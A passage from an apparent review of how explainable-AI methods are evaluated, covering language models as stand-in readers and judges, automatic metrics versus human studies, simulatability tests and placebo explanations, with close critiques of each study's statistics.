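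Language models are attractive stand-ins for readers because researchers can test more configurations with them than any study with people could cover. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 configurations with GPT-4o-mini for about $7 in total. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, and two other methods ranked below giving no explanation at all. The rankings were nearly the same when the researchers repeated part of the work with two Gemini models.

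The experiment also revealed that language models standing in for readers may ignore the explanations they are given. When the classes had ordinary names, such as "surgeon" for a biography, the explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and solving the classification task itself. Explanations clearly helped only after the team replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". A person who can already tell a surgeon's biography from a teacher's might take the same shortcut, but the experiment did not include people. Three language models agreed on the ranking, so it does not depend on any one of them, but they could share habits that people lack. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated and real users tended to support the same conclusions, but acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank these methods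 in the same order. Mayne and colleagues' tests of self-explanations have the same limitation, because the predictors were also models.

Simulated participants have failed to match people on a writing task unrelated to explanations. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o and 30 people edit summaries for a particular audience. When editing for children, GPT-4o produced texts averaging 157 tokens, while people's texts averaged 88. The simulation also suggested that two ways of learning a user's style would improve on the baseline after a single round. With people, only one of them improved over the session, apparently because its users were just cutting sentences. The human groups had only 8 to 13 members each, so the study is a reason for caution about simulated participants in general but supports no definite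 conclusion about explanations.

### Models as judges of quality

Using a model as a judge is simpler still, because it only has to give a rating. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to assess explanations and similar text. The five who worked at large technology companies almost always defaulted to automated judges for open-ended text. Several interviewees found the scores hard to interpret or check.

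Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, compared language models with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. The task was to identify a flower as one of two iris species from four measurements. Each participant saw six flowers with a LIME explanation, a similar flower from the training data, or no explanation. They named the species and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same, 38 times each.

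People and models all gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation, which is an easy distinction to make. They agreed less about the two real explanations, LIME and the similar flower. GPT-4o's ratings of the two differed significantly on all five points, while people's did not differ significantly on any. Understandability was the only point on which the ratings of people and both models did not differ significantly for either kind of explanation. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a moderate difference can easily go undetected with 38 people. GPT-4o's 38 runs also gave almost identical ratings, so they are equivalent to one rater's repeated answers and do not show how ratings vary among readers.

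People's accuracy differed significantly depending on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not, even though it rated the explanations far above having none. Its high ratings for "usefulness" therefore did not reflect any measurable use of the explanations.

A rating of understandability records how clear the explanation seemed to the rater. Two readers can both give it 4 out of 5 when one has understood it and the other has misread it, as the loan applicant misread her counterfactual. A model's rating of the statement "I understand this explanation" is even less relevant, since nobody is asking whether the model can follow it. To compare understanding, researchers would have to give people and the model a test with right answers, both with and without the explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the explanation raises people's scores from 60% to 80%, while the model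 gets 95% either way, and that both rate the explanation 4 out of 5. Their ratings would match perfectly even though people gained 20 points and the model gained none.

GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and its successors may predict human ratings better. But a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a reader, because an explanation can do little to help a model that can already do the task. One professor interviewed by Hossain and colleagues has people annotate a small part of the data and compares their answers with the automated scores. This is a sensible precaution, but it can validate the scores only for the task those people did, so if they gave ratings, it shows that the model can predict ratings.

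## Whether automatic scores predict results with people

An automatic score can replace an experiment with people only if researchers have measured the same explanations both ways and the results agree. The best-known early comparison concerned topic models, which sort the words of a large collection of documents into themes. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it has not seen. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) added a test with people. They took the top words of a topic, such as "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow", inserted a word from outside the topic, such as "apple", and asked people to find the intruder, which is easy if the topic makes sense.

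The correlated topic model generally predicted new documents best, but people tended to find the intruder less often in its topics. This showed that a model can improve on held-out likelihood, the standard score, while becoming harder for people to interpret. The result doesn't count against held-out likelihood as a measure of prediction, since nobody designed it to measure interpretability.

### Saliency maps

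Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, showed 62 people partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. Three saliency methods (the plain gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation) had ranked the pixels, and each picture showed only the highest-ranked ones, at ten levels from 5% to 60% of the image. Each person saw 300 pictures and answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". The computed score was an emotion classifier's accuracy on the same pictures.

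People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, then LRP, then the gradient, and the differences were clearest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The classifier's results followed no consistent order, and at some mask sizes it did best with the gradient. The paper's full title states that the two kinds of metric "are not correlated", but the paper compares average ranks and gives no correlation coefficient.

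This experiment is weaker evidence against computed scores than the title suggests, because people had to recognise a facial expression, which does not require understanding the classifier. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation tests, probably did best because it picks out edges, and the edges of a mouth and eyes are what a person needs to recognise a smile.

The classifier was also very poor. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), an earlier and longer account of the experiment, reports the classifier's results on 69 happy and 45 angry faces, which imply an accuracy of about 59%. Answering "happy" every time would have given 61%. Feeding masked pictures to such a classifier could hardly produce a meaningful ranking of explanation methods.

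Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested people on a task closer to real use. In the study, 320 lay participants saw photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, either from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the prediction. Half the participants judged everyday images and half judged images of dog breeds, with 30 test images per participant.

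The three automatic scores compared each heatmap with a box a person had drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of the map lies inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area the map and the box share by the total area they cover, and the third score counts the map as correct if that ratio exceeds 0.5. For GradCAM on everyday images, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

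These scores measure plausibility, since the classifier may have relied on something outside the box. The result is therefore not evidence on whether faithfulness scores predict human performance. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 per set. The right answer for these images was always "yes", so the correlations cannot show whether better-placed heatmaps help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

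There was also a lot of noise. The numbers of participants and images imply that only about two people judged each image with each kind of heatmap, so an image's accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100%. Noise of this kind weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation that is not noise).

If half the variation in people's accuracy was noise, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.22. A correlation of 0.31 would still be weak, but the published figures probably understate the link.

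### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 in each of three scenarios, with 30 in each experimental group. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images, and repeated this cycle three times in total. The new images had no heatmaps, so that heatmaps couldn't reveal the answers.

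The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. In the first scenario, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that lay people can't easily tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The table also gives a similarity score, explained below.

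| Method | Wolves: usefulness | Wolves: similarity | Leaves: usefulness | Leaves: similarity | Foxes: usefulness | Foxes: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
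| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Several methods helped people predict the classifier on wolves and leaves, and none helped on foxes. Deletion scores did not explain this pattern. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. Two other faithfulness metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. The best method also depended on the scenario. The plain gradient tied for last on wolves and for first on leaves, so a benchmark that gives each method one overall grade could not have been right about both.

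Still, with only six methods, a correlation within one scenario has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Deletion is also a flawed measure of faithfulness, because the way it ranks methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a good deletion score is a poor guide to usefulness, but leaves open whether a better measure of faithfulness would predict usefulness more accurately.

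One computed score predicted usefulness to people much better. Colin and colleagues took the patches that each heatmap marked as most important in the two classes and measured how alike they looked, using a neural-network score that approximates human judgements of similarity. If the marked patches of both foxes show ears, a person knows that the classifier used the ears but not how the ears differ. The figures in the table give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and usefulness across all 18 combinations of method and scenario. The correlation is −0.97 in the wolf scenario and −0.62 in the leaf scenario.

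The researchers were trying to explain results they already had, and much of the overall correlation comes from differences between three scenarios. Similarity is a promising predictor of when heatmaps will help, but it needs testing on new data.

### Highlighted words

Deletion scores have predicted people's results better on text. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, highlighted 10 or 20 words in film reviews and newsgroup posts and asked crowdworkers to guess the classifier's answer, which could be wrong. Five people judged each item. One score was the share of words that had to be deleted, starting with those ranked most important, before the classifier changed its answer. Another was the average fall in the classifier's confidence as the ten highest-ranked words were deleted. Both correlated moderately with people's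 results, though other factors also affected their guesses.

The explanations in this experiment varied widely in quality. To change a neural network's classification of a film review, the researcher had to delete 68% of the words in random order, 20% in the order given by a quick version of LIME, and 6% in the best order. Almost any sensible score can distinguish random highlighting from a competent explanation. To support a claim of a small improvement over competing methods, researchers need a score that can rank competent methods, which is much harder.

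The human task also resembled the computed one. The highlights remained visible while people guessed, and a word like "terrific" tends both to strongly influence the classifier and to show a reader which answer to expect. People could therefore guess well without learning anything they could apply to the next review.

### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations by different scores, mostly ones that reward small and realistic changes. Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. The three commonest ideas are:

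- sparsity = the number of features that differ between x and x′;
- proximity = Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, the total size of the changes;
- closeness = the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training data, often five of them.

Lower scores are supposed to be better for sparsity, proximity and closeness. Suppose a counterfactual raises a loan applicant's income from −0.2 to 0.3 and lowers her debt from 0.4 to 0.1, on scales from −1 to 1. Its sparsity is 2 because two features change, and its proximity is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the five most similar people in the training data lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from the changed applicant, its closeness is the mean of those distances, 0.4.

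In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings with seven such metrics, the three above and four others. Diversity measures how independent the changed features are of one another. The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separate classifiers give to the new class. The trust score measures how much nearer x′ is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Completeness measures how much of the model's most important evidence the changes affect.

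Liedeker and colleagues generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict mushroom edibility, obesity level and heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 of them, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They also averaged the five ratings into one quality score.

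| Data | Counterfactuals | Main correlations between metrics and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64, including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52, for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |
| All three | 85 | 0.31 for trust score, below 0.1 in size for the other six |

The near-zero figures in the last row are partly an effect of pooling the datasets. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data, so the two correlations largely cancel out. A metric whose correlation changes sign between datasets is useless as a general measure of quality, even though it is related to ratings within each dataset.

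Even the direction of the correlations is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale. The paper concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to mushrooms. But if the ratings were not reversed, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

The samples were also small, so each dataset gave an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was at least 0.5. With 25 heart-disease counterfactuals, an observed correlation of 0 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.4. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use, which is reasonable, but the study could easily have missed one between 0.3 and 0.5. False positives are also likely. Testing seven metrics against six outcomes on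 three datasets makes 126 comparisons, and about six would reach significance by chance even if no metric were related to the ratings.

Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. In the example they examined most closely, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals. That result was probably due partly to luck, because it was the best of 127 combinations tested on 25 explanations.

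These results are all based on ratings, and participants never had to use a counterfactual to predict what the model would do. One of the five questions was about the prediction rather than the explanation. Answers to all five were so strongly correlated that they seem to reflect one general impression. A metric that fails to predict these ratings could therefore still predict whether a loan applicant draws the right conclusion from her counterfactual.

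### Scores trained on human ratings

If existing scores don't match people's ratings, researchers can train one that does. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 annotators rate explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers. Each of about 21,000 explanations received five ratings on every question. The researchers trained a score called PASTA to predict these ratings. A pretrained network turns the picture with its heatmap into a list of numbers, and a smaller network converts that list and the class label into a predicted rating. For explanations made of concepts, the pretrained network takes a sentence as input instead.

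The table gives rank correlations with the most common of the five ratings, for images and explanation methods not in the training data.

| Question | PASTA | One human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain this class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted overall? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Would people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |

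The human figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own rating seems to have counted towards the most common rating. PASTA clearly learned something about plausibility that carried over to new methods, but it learned much less about which explanations people find easy to understand.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also checked PASTA against an existing benchmark on three methods, two of which were absent from PASTA's training. Both ranked guided backpropagation last, but the benchmark ranked RISE above GradCAM, while PASTA ranked GradCAM very slightly above RISE. The researchers still describe the rankings as consistent. The benchmark was an automatic imitation of human saliency judgements, so this check involved no new people.

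PASTA cannot measure faithfulness, because it scores a heatmap without using the classifier. Two identical heatmaps for the same picture and label get the same score even if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random one. When the researchers altered RISE to maximise the PASTA score alone, its maps highlighted regions that had no basis in the model and omitted others. The researchers warn that such explanations may be useless.

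Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, present REX, a system that withholds a prediction when the explanation for it is likely to be bad. REX learns from the explanation itself, computed scores of faithfulness and stability, and human labels. To test it with people, they collected ratings of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal. Five annotators rated each explanation.

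The researchers measured success by the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. REX reached 0.64, and a version of PASTA adapted to tables of numbers reached 0.53. Both had an easier task than they would in practice, because the researchers had removed explanations on which annotators disagreed. REX had scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five datasets with simulated judgements. Much of that success came from the test's design, because the researchers had defined a good explanation partly by the same faithfulness and stability scores that REX received as inputs.

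Work outside XAI suggests that this kind of training can require little human data. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a score to fewer than 100 human judgements of AI output such as travel plans and product descriptions. The method generates possible criteria for a language-model judge, adds suitable metrics from a library of 48, and weights them all by how well they predict the human judgements. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the score's rank agreement with people (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.15 to 0.38 over five tasks, better than every alternative tested. The lowest figure was for predicting whether programmers accepted a suggested piece of code, the only task that measured behaviour. None of the tasks involved explanations of a model, so the method is still an idea to try in XAI.

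### What would justify a proxy

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers would have to show that a computed score predicts how well people perform a specific task before relying on it. Researchers would test whether stability and sparsity help in each task instead of assuming that they improve every explanation. The proposal offers a cheaper complement to experiments with people, but Moshkovitz and colleagues say it cannot fully replace them. They do not specify how strong the link between score and performance must be or how to establish it.

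The outcome has to be named first, because success on one says little about another. Guided backpropagation came first when people had to recognise faces and last when PASTA predicted their ratings. Nor can researchers chain correlations together. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with ratings, and ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with measured understanding. The correlation between the score and understanding can then lie anywhere from

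0.5 × 0.5 − (1 − 0.5²) = −0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 + (1 − 0.5²) = 1.

A score trained on ratings therefore needs its own test against understanding before anyone uses it as evidence of understanding.

The correlation between scores and human outcomes must also be strong enough for the decisions that depend on it. If a score and a human outcome are jointly normal with correlation r, the probability that the better-scoring of two explanations is also better for people is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

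| Correlation | Chance that the better score picks the better explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.31 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

The only clear correlation in Liedeker and colleagues' pooled data was 0.31. A score with that correlation would pick the better of two candidates about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That might be enough to discard the worst of a thousand candidates before an experiment with people, but it would not support a claim that one method is better than another.

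A score meant to compare methods also needs to be validated across many methods. Liedeker and colleagues generated all their counterfactuals with a single method, so even strong correlations would have applied only to choosing among that method's outputs. An observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.98 with six methods, and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. Colin and colleagues report that testing one method in one scenario costs about $50, so testing 20 would cost around $1,000. At least for lay participants and simple tasks, cost is a weak reason to use an unvalidated proxy.

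Researchers should then fix the score's formula and its expected direction, and test it on methods and tasks that were not used to choose it. New tasks matter because, in the mushroom and obesity results, a diversity score adopted because of one dataset would have favoured the wrong explanations in the other. Researchers also need to test the score again once developers start training methods on it. PASTA was linked with human ratings on ordinary heatmaps, but when RISE was optimised for PASTA, its maps did not stay tied to the model.

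Colin and colleagues' similarity score is a good candidate for such a test. Researchers could choose ten new pairs of classes, publish a prediction of the pairs for which heatmaps will help people, and only then recruit participants. If the predictions held for new pairs and new methods, later papers could use similarity to decide where heatmaps are worth trying, though not as evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

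## Ratings, confidence and measured understanding

Someone who rates an explanation 6 out of 7 is reporting that she is satisfied, trusts the model or feels she has understood it. Researchers can test whether she has understood it by asking her to predict the model's output, predict how that output changes when the input changes, or find the model's mistakes. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 user studies, found that explanations had positive effects on people's sense of understanding but mixed effects on their tested understanding.

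### Simulatability and answers that leak

The usual test of understanding is simulatability, measured by forward or counterfactual simulation. In most recent experiments, a person doing the counterfactual task sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. Previously, the task was to propose a change to the input. Both kinds of simulation measure agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), for example, tests explanations of a bird classifier and counts a participant's prediction as correct if it matches the class the model picked, even when the model has named the wrong bird.

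The benefit of an explanation is the difference it makes:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An explanation can inflate this gain by revealing the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people correctly predict a classifier's output for 62 of 100 film reviews. The researcher then adds a LIME explanation that includes the classifier's estimated probability that the review is positive, and people get 98 right. The 36-point gain comes from reading the answer off the screen. If they get 62 right again on 100 new reviews without explanations, the explanations have not taught them to predict the classifier's output.

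Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found this flaw in three earlier studies, including Nguyen's test with highlighted words. They designed an experiment with four safeguards. In forward simulation, people studied explanations of one set of inputs and made predictions about another. As a baseline, they also made predictions after studying the same examples without explanations.

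The third safeguard was to balance the test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. The film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary reviews a participant could have predicted about 81% of its outputs just by judging every review correctly. On the balanced set, the same strategy would get only 50%. Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, a method whose explanations apply to only a few inputs would look better than it is.

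### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census-style data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the study used four explanation methods. Anchor gives a short rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The prototype method shows the typical example that is most similar to the input, according to the model. The composite method combines these three with LIME.

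The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations, with 95% margins of error. The first two columns split the answers by dataset, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
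| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income data and the prototype method in counterfactual simulation. About one in 20 would reach significance by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show that the other methods are useless, because each combination of method and dataset had only about four completed tests, which makes the margins wide.

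Hase and Bansal write that any improvement between the two rounds must come from the explanations. But participants also saw the study examples and answered the test items a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations. The repetition probably helped little, since forward accuracy fell slightly with three of the five methods.

An explanation can look reasonable and still leave people unable to predict the model's output. In one case, the classifier judged a sentence about "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing a few other words made the prediction negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it could not help anyone predict that change.

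Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the best rated on both datasets, yet they brought no clear gain in accuracy. Ratings also didn't predict who would answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range includes zero, but it also includes effects large enough to matter. If each step in rating added 5 percentage points, accuracy would be about 20 percentage points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2. Hase and Bansal therefore say only that they found no evidence of a link.

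### Models with their workings in view

A much larger set of experiments tested models that people can read directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked a total of 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights and half saw a black box. A further group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so only their presentation differed.

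Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, by a margin of 12 standard errors. The weights stayed on screen, but participants still had to apply them to each apartment, so this was not the kind of leak described earlier. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only after running the experiment, but it recurred in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the US average. A faithful and complete account of a model can therefore make people worse at predicting its output than no account would.

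Predicting the model well did not make people better at finding its mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. When the researchers added a note in a later experiment that such apartments were unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. This suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout.

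Stated confidence was no better a guide to behaviour. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple, open model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but their own price estimates were no closer to the model's. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

### Confidence and language models' explanations of themselves

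Language models' explanations of their own answers are written to be readable, so readers are likely to feel that they understand. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations on 28 student volunteers. In one item, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants predicted whether it would answer "yes" or "no" if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

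Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. The extra confidence can't all have gone to correct answers. Even if people had given full confidence to every correct answer in the second phase, their wrong answers must have averaged

(4.38 − 0.634 × 5) / 0.366 = 3.3,

which is slightly above their average for all answers before they saw any explanation. (This assumes that both averages cover the same answers.) People were thus more confident when wrong with an explanation than they had been overall without one.

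The bowling item suggests why, since a reader can find support for either answer in GPT-4's explanation. The explanation mentioned the Oscars' shape and weight, which are no longer obstacles in the new question, but it also said that the game would damage them. In another item, a participant who had predicted correctly switched to a wrong answer because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question.

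The gain in accuracy was small for every type of question:

| How the new question was made | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding facts to the question | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replacing a key word | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reversing an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
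| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With 100 questions of each type, the overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. The 95% margin on this difference is about five percentage points either way if the answers are independent. The margin could be wider because each person answered many questions, or narrower if answers to the same questions are compared. Either way, the result is compatible with a small benefit or none, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that the experiment had little power to detect small effects. Confidence rose far more, relative to the scale used to measure it.

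The order of the phases is a further problem. Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so both gains also include any effect of seeing a question again and having more time to think about it. Participants may also have reported more confidence because the second phase was visibly meant to help them. A group that answered twice without explanations would have made it possible to subtract these effects:

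effect of explanation = (second − first, with explanation) − (second − first, without explanation).

If repetition alone had raised accuracy by two points, the explanations would have had no effect. If repetition had lowered accuracy, perhaps because people were tired, the explanations would have helped more than the measured gain. Reversing the order for half the participants would not work with the same questions, because people would remember the explanations.

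Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models and found much larger gains, averaging about 0.31 for the weaker model and 0.15 for the stronger one. Most of this came from a difference in scoring, because the models could decline to answer and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. When the weaker model read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning for questions that GPT-4 had also written, it answered 91% of them instead of 57%, and its overall accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose only from 0.84 to 0.88. The explanation had mainly made it answer more often, much as it had made people more confident. Where the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's, they agreed only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also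 mentions the problem that Poché and colleagues met, that such models can bypass the explanation.

### Placebo explanations

If people feel they understand whenever they see something that looks like an explanation, an empty explanation should satisfy them too. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested it with an AI agent that taught chess tactics to online workers. When workers made a mistake in practice, the agent showed them the best move. One group also got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Another got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the agent had just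 shown them the best move. A third got no explanation. All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a separate experiment with the same three groups and similar survey questions, and cites the chess study as earlier work. Its 189 participants, from a different recruitment site, chose the ages at which imaginary people should claim US Social Security pensions to receive the most money. An online calculator supplied the right answers. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments, while the placebo was that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The test measured how closely people matched the calculator's output on new cases, so it was a form of forward simulation.

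| Result on the final test | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Average error in claiming age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Useful explanations beat placebos significantly in both experiments, and placebos never beat having no explanation on the final test. The evidence that useful explanations beat no explanation is weaker. The difference was not significant in the chess experiment and narrowly missed significance for error in the pension experiment (p = 0.073), though people with useful explanations in the pension experiment earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The chess results exclude 44% of the test attempts, because people left them unfinished, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The share excluded was nearly the same in each group, so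 the exclusions probably didn't favour one kind of explanation.

Ratings did not separate the useful explanations from the placebos. In the chess experiment, none of the three ratings (satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the agent, and how much the explanations seemed to help) differed significantly between groups, but with only about 30 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The pension experiment provides better evidence because the researchers tested whether the ratings were equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This was established only for satisfaction with the agent, and narrowly (p = 0.048). The other two ratings did not pass the test, and both leaned towards the useful explanations.

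The ratings also differed in how strongly they correlated with performance in the pension experiment. A negative correlation means that people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors.

| Rating | Participants | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice | 189 | −0.39 |
| How much the explanations helped | 126 | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | 126 | −0.07 |

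The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoying it or enjoying working with it, and there is no obvious reason to expect enjoyment to go with accuracy. The other ratings covered whether the practice had prepared people for the test and whether the explanations had helped them understand. These ratings had a real but modest link with performance. Satisfaction with the practice accounts for about 15% of the variation in error (0.39 squared).

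Even that link overstates how well people could judge their own understanding, because they saw their error and bonus after every test answer and filled in the survey only at the end. Participants who had just seen themselves do well had good reason to say that the practice had prepared them. To find out whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers would have to ask them before showing any results.

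### Specifications that are supposed to be readable

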